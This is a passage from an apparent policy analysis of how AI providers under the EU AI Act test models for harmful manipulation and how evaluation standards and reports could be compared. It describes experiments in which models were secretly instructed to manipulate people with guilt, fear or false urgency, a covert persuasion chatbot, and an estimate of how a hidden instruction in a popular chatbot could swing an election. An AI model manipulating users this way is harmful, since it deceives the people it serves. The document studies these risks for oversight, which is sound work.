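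But monitoring works only where the provider can see how people use the model, and it often finds a campaign after some of the harm has occurred. It is also poorly suited to catching the central bank fraud, which might take a single conversation that looks like help with an ordinary letter. The Code also requires an estimate for every systemic risk the provider identifies, even when the research is at an early stage. The estimate can be vague in that case, since Measure 3.4 accepts estimates in words.

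The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. For manipulation, it refers to a "risk tier" that may change with further research, but it does not appear to describe one. This is the public summary of OpenAI's Framework, so the full version sent to the AI Office may contain more. An outside tester could not tell from the public wording alone whether a model had reached the tier.

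### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic also has separate documents for its own policy and for legal compliance. In December 2025, it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in response to California's law. According to Anthropic's transparency page as of July 2026, the framework covers harmful manipulation among other risks and has a tiered system for assessing them.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for manipulation. The policy's page gives no specific reason for this, but it describes the policy as concerned with catastrophic risks and lists election integrity among the other areas the company studies. The thresholds also omit cyber offence, so the omission of manipulation doesn't show that Anthropic ranks it below every other specified risk.

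Google has kept a single document. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI tentatively welcomes this choice. With two documents, a company can meet a legal duty on manipulation while leaving manipulation out of the policy that sets out its own priorities. OpenAI, for instance, still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. For the AI Office, though, the number of documents matters less than whether the tiers for manipulation are measurable.

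### The signatories' taskforce

Signatories could work out common wording in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, the AI Office chairs this group, which is meant to help companies apply the Code coherently.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about the real-world use and behaviour of models could support monitoring and the assessment of systemic risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information is especially relevant to manipulation, because users' aims and the reach of their campaigns become visible only after release. The taskforce considered it a complement to tests before release, whereas OpenAI would rely mainly on monitoring for many manipulation risks. If companies shared data on the size of the influence operations they detect,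 they would have a better basis for the assumption about reach that a manipulation tier needs.

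## Measuring harmful manipulation in experiments

Even without data on a campaign's reach, a provider can count how often its model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and measure how much the model changes what people believe or do (efficacy).

Propensity tests and efficacy tests can't replace each other. Suppose one model tries to make users feel guilty in 30% of its replies, which irritates them so much that nobody changes their mind. Another does so in only 2% of its replies but persuades 10% of users, mostly with plausible factual claims. A propensity test would rank the first model as more dangerous, and an efficacy test would do the reverse. The efficacy test also wouldn't show whether the second model had manipulated anyone, since its claims might have been true. A model can even change opinions without trying to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations,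 found that models shifted people's opinions without being instructed to persuade.

### Funds, supplements and petitions

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their employer, Google.

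Participants first stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy task, they rated their support for a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which was more effective but had more side effects or risks.

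The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group read flip cards with short arguments. The other two chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, and in both the model had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For one of these groups, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

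The flip cards were also one-sided. In the finance task, they gave three arguments for the promoted fund and three against its rival. The experiment therefore shows how much more the model influences people than one-sided reading does, which is a harder comparison than one with no persuasion.

Afterwards, participants stated their view again. Those who started on the opposite side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started neutral or in agreement counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. Participants then had two chances to act. They could sign a petition or ask to consult an adviser, and they could put some of their bonus into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

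The percentages below come from the study's counts. The last column compares the model that had manipulative instructions with the cards.

| Task and outcome | Cards | Model with goal only | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
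| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
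| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

An odds ratio compares the people who did something with those who didn't, in two groups. In the finance task, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative model and 175 did not, against 153 and 282 with the cards:

(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44

The share of people who changed sides rose from 35 to 65 per cent. That is less than double, so the figure of 3.44 doesn't mean that 3.44 times as many people changed sides.

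The model generally had more effect on what people believed than on what they did. It had no clear effect on requests for an adviser in either finance or health, and the rise in donations could be due to chance.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more willing to act in the policy and health tasks, although fewer of them strengthened their views. None of the three countries is in the EU, so a signatory couldn't assume that the figures hold for EU countries.

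### How the cards changed the ranking

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They warn that the cards may explain part of the difference. The health cards, which participants believed were reviews from a focus group, were much more persuasive than the finance cards, which imitated analysts' views. The model may also have been worse at discussing health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health task than in the others.

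The counts suggest that this warning deserves more weight than the ranking. After talking to the manipulative model, 59 per cent of the relevant participants strengthened their view in the health task, 56 per cent in policy and 49 per cent in finance. Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards persuaded so few people. If they had worked as well as the health cards, the odds ratio would have been about 0.7 instead of 4.76, and the model would have looked less persuasive than the cards. Finance does come first for changing sides, with or without the comparison to the cards, but health comes last only when compared with its cards.

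A tier defined as "an odds ratio above 2" would therefore depend heavily on who wrote the cards. A provider could fix this by using the same style of card in every domain and adding a group that receives no arguments.

The researchers also conclude that a result in one domain does not predict the result in another, and that providers should test in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use the model. This conclusion is better supported, because the results differ between tasks even within the same column of the table. In health, manipulative instructions raised the share of people who changed sides from 41 to 55 per cent, but in policy they made no significant difference.

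### More manipulation, much the same effect

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model check each reply in the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and turning people against another group. At least one technique appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. The instructions more than tripled this share but hardly increased the number of people the model persuaded.

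Some techniques may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the difference. A model might, for example, appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

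The efficacy figures count every change of mind, including those that came from sound arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive" efficacy. The figures therefore do not show that the model manipulated 65 per cent of the finance group. To find evidence of distortion, a tester would also have to compare people's beliefs with the facts.

### What makes a model persuasive

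The largest persuasion experiments did fact-check what the models said. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average set-up, moved people's views by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

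Personalised targeting, one of the means named in the Code, added only 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64). Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about five times as much. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individuals, although at least one other study has found that messages matched to a reader's personality work better. A provider that tested only personalisation would probably be testing one of the weaker methods.

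The two teams disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. Argyle and colleagues found effects of 2.5 to 4 points and no evidence that talking to the AI worked better than reading a single generic message. In the larger British experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The disagreement matters for risk because a campaign can send a message to far more people than it can persuade to chat.

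About 81 per cent of the claims in the British experiments were accurate, but the share tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what made the models persuasive, though. A Llama model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and a model that quickly produces dozens of claims gets more of them wrong.

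People are bad at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that it had lied. False claims can therefore leave people misinformed even if the claims add nothing to the persuasive effect, so a provider should report accuracy alongside efficacy.

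That study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models moved people's views 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

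Changes in belief are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a short conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue changed attitudes most but produced the fewest extra signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.05, although with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. However, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A test of beliefs alone could therefore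 miss a campaign that gets one side's supporters to act.

The 2025 experiments also suggest that the risk of manipulation is not limited to the most advanced models. A tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size on a laptop, where no provider's safeguards would apply.

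### Tests without people

Because human trials are slow compared with the pace of releases, providers have good reason to look for automated substitutes.

One option is to replace the participants with simulated users. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a test in which models tried to change other models' votes, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. The same arguments might not work on people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models' reactions to persuasive arguments agreed only slightly with those of humans, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178, not far above chance. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than humans did, so a simulated trial could underestimate a model that manipulates people through their emotions.

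*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated users matched human changes of opinion only when given realistic starting views. Even then, their opinions tended to change more often and in smaller steps than people's did. Simulation also becomes less convenient if a provider has to survey real people to get those starting views.

Simulated users also affect how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of the model's replies that used manipulative techniques rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when it was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it was not. The simulation correctly showed a higher rate with the instructions than without them, but it more than doubled both rates.

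A second shortcut is to keep the conversation but have an AI model score it. The AI judge in the same study agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples. On a set of harder cases, it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time, and those raters did not find the technique in about three in ten of the replies it flagged. However, the human ratings were no more reliable as a standard. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with laypeople, and their agreement with laypeople was no better than chance. A propensity of 8.8 per cent is therefore a rough figure as long as people disagree on what counts as an appeal to guilt.

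Even a method that identified every manipulative technique correctly would not measure how much those techniques affect people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked an AI model for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as promoting a product or making the user more dependent on it. Scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Models used to predict the movement directly did better, but their correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 account for at most a quarter of the variation between people.

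The easiest test is to ask a model to manipulate someone and see whether it refuses. A benchmark called PersuSafety does this with unethical persuasion tasks. It has no human participants, so its scores can't be compared with effects on people. It tests a safeguard, but incompletely, because a model may accept an instruction that only gives it a goal and looks harmless. In the policy task, such an instruction led to nearly as many changed minds as an explicit order to manipulate.

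Automated tests are still useful for deciding which versions of a model need a human trial. If the rate of manipulative techniques doubles from one version to another when the same judge scores both, the provider should find out why, even if neither rate is exact.

### From one conversation to an election

A risk estimate needs more than the effect per conversation. In the earlier example of an election with 40 million votes and a margin of 200,000, a campaign had to switch about 100,000 voters. Suppose the campaign advertises a chatbot a month before the vote. All the figures in this table are invented.

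| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| See the advert | 20 million voters | 20,000,000 |
| Have a conversation | 1 in 100 | 200,000 |
| Switch sides by the end | 10 in 100 | 20,000 |
| Still hold the new view on election day | 40 in 100 | 8,000 |
| Resist counter-messages | 75 in 100 | 6,000 |

Six thousand switched votes would narrow the margin by 12,000 but not change the result. The campaign would need nearly 17 times as many conversations, about 3.3 million, to overturn it.

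Published evidence gives some idea of how realistic each assumption is. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured the conversation rate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages.

Ten switches per hundred conversations is probably too high for an election. Effects of that size come from policy questions, where many people have no firm view. Lin and colleagues tested conversations about real candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, with 2,306 participants in the American experiment, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that support for the promoted candidate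 rose by only 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

The evidence on decay is more consistent. About a third of that effect remained after a month, compared with 36 to 42 per cent in the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a 13-point effect fell to about 5 points after five weeks. A campaign could avoid most of this loss by waiting until the last day, raising the total from 6,000 votes to nearly 15,000.

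Counter-messages vary in how well they work. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that people were about as likely to be persuaded by a message when they knew an AI had written it. Warnings that a model is politically biased do seem to help, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Training also seems to help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training had 0.58 times the odds of being persuaded later. If half of them would otherwise have been persuaded, training would cut that share to about 37 per cent, a reduction close to the quarter in the table. But the whole group in the experiment was trained, whereas few of a campaign's targets would be.

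Getting enough people to take part is a bigger obstacle than money. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation with an unpaid version of the advert, including the cost of running the model. At that price, 3.3 million conversations would cost about $12 million. But they estimate that even showing the paid advert to 130 million American adults would produce only about 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages.

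They also calculate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that the conversations are as effective in the real world as in the experiment, while the adverts keep only 1 per cent of their effect. That 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts. With the panel's median estimate of 14 per cent, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

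### Persuasion in ordinary use

Real influence campaigns rarely allow a clean measurement of their effects, because people aren't randomly assigned to see them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode showed that a popular chatbot can spread a political claim very widely and that people notice when it does so clumsily, but not how many users believed the claim. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly also use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, but these reports aren't evidence that the conversations influence people.

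The closest measured equivalent to a covert campaign is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

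Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from zero to 0.069. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the experiment moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the question was yes-or-no, the hidden persuasion shifted 1 person in 100 and the open conversation shifted 21 in 100.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income and mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068, so low exposure wasn't the only problem. A passing remark is presumably weaker than a long conversation full of facts. Users in the persuasion group also rated the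 chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

Velez and colleagues argue that experiments with paid conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot, but their argument is less reassuring if someone controls a chatbot that millions of people already use. Suppose 20 million voters use a chatbot with a hidden instruction to favor one side, and by election day it has switched 1 in 100 of their votes. If counter-messages win back a quarter of those, 150,000 switched votes remain. Since each one changes the margin by two, they would overturn a margin of 200,000. Switching about 0.67 in 100 would be enough to do so.

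The field experiment can't confirm or rule out such an effect, because the 95 per cent interval for its yes-or-no question ran from −1.6 to 3.7 in 100. A similar trial would need more than 80,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.67 in 100. The effect in a national election may well be smaller, since Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have fixed opinions and would expect smaller effects in a prominent race. Outsiders could also catch the operator by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

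A provider therefore needs at least two risk scenarios for manipulation. In the first, an outsider has to compete for people's attention, and the provider mainly needs to measure the effect of a full conversation. In the second, someone changes the instructions of a product people already trust, and the provider needs to measure how often the model would find an opportunity to manipulate users and how much effect a brief remark has. A single efficacy score from conversations with paid participants would overstate the effect in the second scenario and would not measure its reach.

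### What researchers may not do to people

Ethics limits how closely any trial can resemble the harm in the Code. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so their funds, supplements and non-profits were all fictitious and the stakes were bonuses of a few dollars. A review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and participants had to watch a video explaining the deception and pass a quiz on it. These precautions are sensible, but they leave a provider to guess how someone who risked a dollar on a model's advice would behave with their savings.

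Asking for consent also makes an experiment less realistic. Participants in the field experiment knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on their guard, whereas the targets of a covert campaign get no warning. Researchers would learn more if they gave no warning either, but they would then be subjecting people to the manipulation that the test is meant to prevent.

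Some trials also affect the politics they study. In the petition experiments, people gave their names and email addresses to real campaigns before the researchers explained the purpose. If hidden persuasion switched 0.67 votes per 100 people treated, a trial with 80,000 voters, half of them in the treatment group, would switch about 270 votes. That would hardly matter nationally but could decide a local contest. Arguing equally often for each side reduces the problem, though the effects may not cancel exactly.

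All these experiments recruited members of the public, so they provide little evidence about high-stakes decision-makers. To test a case such as the central bank fraud, a provider could run an exercise with the bank's agreement and no real money, adapting the fake phishing emails that many employers send to their staff. No comparable exercise could test whether a companion chatbot can keep a lonely fourteen-year-old awake all night. For harms like that, a provider will have to rely on tests before release of the model's propensity to manipulate, and on monitoring afterwards.

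## Testing standards and the duty to use the state of the art

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A standardised protocol fixes the tasks, settings and scoring so that different testers get comparable results. But the state of the art changes whenever someone finds a better way to test, so a provider may struggle to meet both requirements at once.

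AISI's work on token budgets shows why it is hard to make test results both comparable and accurate. A protocol that limited each attempt at a hacking task to 2.5 million tokens would have given results that were comparable but far too low. If each provider chose its own budget, one could use 2.5 million tokens and report a time horizon of 2 hours, while another used 50 million and reported 14 hours for an equally capable model.

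### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines three terms. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk. "State of the art" refers to the leading edge of research, governance and technology in the field, which is more advanced than best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the provider uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

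Best practice therefore depends on what a small group of companies accepts. If they all considered a multiple-choice quiz the best test of hacking ability, it would be best practice. The state of the art doesn't depend on these companies' agreement, because the forefront of research includes work by universities and government institutes.

The table shows how the terms apply to tests of whether a model can break into a company network, assuming that providers generally accept the small token budget as the best method.

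| Test | Best practice? | State of the art? | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt | Yes | No, since larger budgets reveal more | For a quick check between full assessments, probably |
| The same tasks with 50 million tokens and a tool for tracking earlier work | Not until providers accept it | Probably | Yes |
| A new technique that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | No | Possibly | Not on its own, because it doesn't show whether the model can break in |

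The Code requires at least state-of-the-art methods for model evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling, risk estimates and tests of safeguards. The safeguards themselves, the safety margin and monitoring after release only have to be appropriate. A recital allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk, but this exception is narrow because failing a task is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

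CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, believes the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum well above current industry practice. If so, a provider can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use it too.

Taken literally, the definitions imply that a method stops being state of the art once every provider accepts it as the best available, because it is then best practice. A protocol that had become standard among providers could never meet the Code's requirement. Article 55 doesn't define the state of the art and only requires protocols to reflect it. A more sensible reading is that a shared protocol is good enough until research produces something clearly better.

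Someone still has to notice when that happens. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's text, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a technical foresight unit. Providers can also make the case themselves, since under the recitals a more efficient method counts as an advance if the provider demonstrates equal or better safety outcomes. To show that a more efficient test is equally good, a provider would presumably have to run it and the existing test on the same models at least once.

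### What only a harmonised standard can do

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity" with the duties the standard covers.

If a harmonised standard required 300 trials of each safeguard, a provider that ran them as specified would be presumed to have met that part of its duty. A regulator who thought 300 too few would have to overcome that presumption. Under the Code, the provider can offer the same 300 trials as evidence, but no presumption applies, so the AI Office can answer that the model needed more.

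Some writers say the Code has the stronger effect. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that compliance with the Code "provides a presumption of conformity". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, writes that providers sign the Code to create a "presumption of compliance".

Following a code of practice does not give a provider a presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published, but grants the presumption only to those who comply with such a standard. Article 56 doesn't extend it to codes. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union", but did not attach a presumption to that status. The Digital Omnibus has since abolished formal approval, which makes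 it even harder to argue that codes carry the presumption.

The difference may rarely matter to a signatory that keeps its commitments, because the Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep them. It would matter in a dispute about whether a particular test was good enough.

### European standards for models

No harmonised standard covers the duties in Article 55. In the months after the Code appeared, the Commission had not requested one, and the standards now in progress are for high-risk AI systems. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them in response to a request from May 2023. Gardhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these standards were expected in the fourth quarter of that year. The delay in these standards was a main reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

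That is about three and a half years from request to expected delivery. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would arrive in mid-2030. OpenAI released its last two Astra models about eleven weeks apart, and at that pace it would release about sixteen more in the meantime.

The Code can change faster, and its chairs recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Signatories must also reassess their own Frameworks at least every 12 months and keep them at or above the state of the art. This is the fastest way to improve tests, but because each provider does it separately, it is also the least likely to produce tests that can be compared across providers.

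Even a finished standard might not include a pass mark. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the standard on accuracy for high-risk systems sets out metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy that a system must reach before it can be sold.

### What the existing guidance tells a tester

Without a European standard, testers can turn to international guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. In February 2026 it published a list of points its members agree on and questions they have not settled. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the list, and the table compares it with the Code.

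| Agreed advice to testers | Related open question | Rule in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the evaluation is for before designing it | Should evaluations use risk models? | Providers must model each systemic risk |
| Explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the work | What should testers keep confidential? | The AI Office gets all relevant results; the public gets summaries at most |
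| Test best-case performance or expected use, depending on the purpose | What should testers prioritise when money and time are short? | Elicitation must match both likely misusers and the expected use |
| Report each evaluation separately, with findings that non-specialists can understand | How flexible should report templates be? | A list of required contents |
| Design tests with real-world conditions in mind | How should testers evaluate whole AI systems? | Tests must include tools and scaffolding like those in expected use |

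The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but the institutes have not agreed that an evaluation needs a risk model at all. Some of their hesitation is reasonable, because a test on a public benchmark may not be meant to measure risk. That reason does not apply when a provider uses the result to justify releasing a model.

The network recommends testing in several languages and cultural contexts, since safeguards may work differently in each. Appendix 3 of the Code, which contains the rules for evaluations, doesn't mention languages. The EU has 24 official languages, so a provider that expects its model to be used across the Union should probably test in more than just English to match the "expected use context".

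The network completed its first best-practice document in summer 2026, mainly for third-party evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four parts:

- how to define an objective and choose suitable benchmarks;
- how to keep evaluations comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how testers score them;
- how to improve elicitation over several rounds;
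- how to run tests, keep logs and find faults.

The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a best-practice publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AISI presents the two as complementary, with the network adding more specific recommendations for outside evaluators on topics such as elicitation. Providers testing AI agents have less agreed practice to follow, and the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

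Members have also proposed answers to some of the open questions. France's institute, INESIA, recommends that testers with limited resources first ask which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show a signal. This is sensible for a routine check but riskier for the full assessment before release, because a light test can miss an ability that appears only with a larger budget. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous data sets and details of successful jailbreaks. A second tester could then follow the method but would need confidential access to repeat the test exactly.

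None of this guidance binds a provider. According to the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, but the network's advice is weaker than a formal standard. Still, a provider that departed from that advice without explanation would find it harder to argue that its tests were state of the art, particularly because the EU belongs to the network.

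### Complete reports that are hard to compare

A Model Report must explain how the provider ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities. Two reports can contain all of this and still be hard to compare. Suppose one provider reports that its model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points, from 20 to 30 per cent. Another reports that its model raises success by 60 per cent, from 5 to 8 per cent. The second figure sounds worse, but the rise is only 3 percentage points. Requiring both providers to report how many people succeeded in each group would prevent this confusion, although the two studies might still have used different tasks or participants.

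GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It identified two other obstacles to oversight. Evaluations have focused on ordinary public release, with less consistent coverage of other settings, such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access to a model. Outsiders also have little information about how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk.

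The report makes nine recommendations, with five priorities. Providers should:

- assess the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards perform and withstand misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

The fourth recommendation would have helped with OpenAI's Critical tier for cyber offence, since the company had not specified what it would do when a model reached that tier. The recommendation on trusted access addresses cases where a provider could accurately report that its public model refuses nearly all dangerous biology questions, while a version for approved laboratories answers many of them. The AI Office would then need a separate estimate of how likely someone is to misuse or steal a laboratory's access.

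GovAI has a stake in this area. SecureBio (2026) reports that it and GovAI belong to a consortium that will monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the AI Office. This interest doesn't undermine the finding about comparability, which matches other evidence. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. The state of the art is supposed to go beyond best practice, but there may be no best practice in this area.

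### Common formats for reporting

A common reporting format is easier to agree on than a common test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report should cover who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The report should also state the justifications, assumptions and limitations for each of these.

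Twenty reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025 averaged 0.86 on a scale where 0 means no information on an item, 1 means minimal information and 2 means comprehensive information. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what was tested (1.25), and worst on access (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). The scores measure only how much a report disclosed, so a full description of a bad test could score well.

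The Code was published after those reports and fills part of the gap. Measure 7.3 requires providers to describe the access and resources that their internal and external evaluators received, but not how they chose or paid the external ones. Payment matters because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to influence audits in their favour.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a record designed for comparing large numbers of benchmark results. It combines information on the model, the benchmark and the test run, much of it collected automatically. It links each score to a specific part of a benchmark and a scoring rule. One score of 99.4 per cent "on MATH", for instance, is the accuracy on one set of advanced questions within a 500-question version of that benchmark.

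They applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the results, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. These overlapping reports are a small and possibly unusual part of the data, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single report.

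The format is voluntary, and evaluators can leave fields empty. An automatic system can't recover a setting that nobody published. The AI Office could solve both problems for Model Reports by requiring a short list of fields, including the token budget, the number of runs, the treatment of refusals and the raw counts behind each percentage. Providers already have this information, so reporting it should take little extra work.

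### Should the law fix the test itself?

Common reporting would show how providers' tests differ, but providers would still choose their own tests. Critics object that a company largely decides what counts as compliance when it picks its own tests, scoring rules and tiers.

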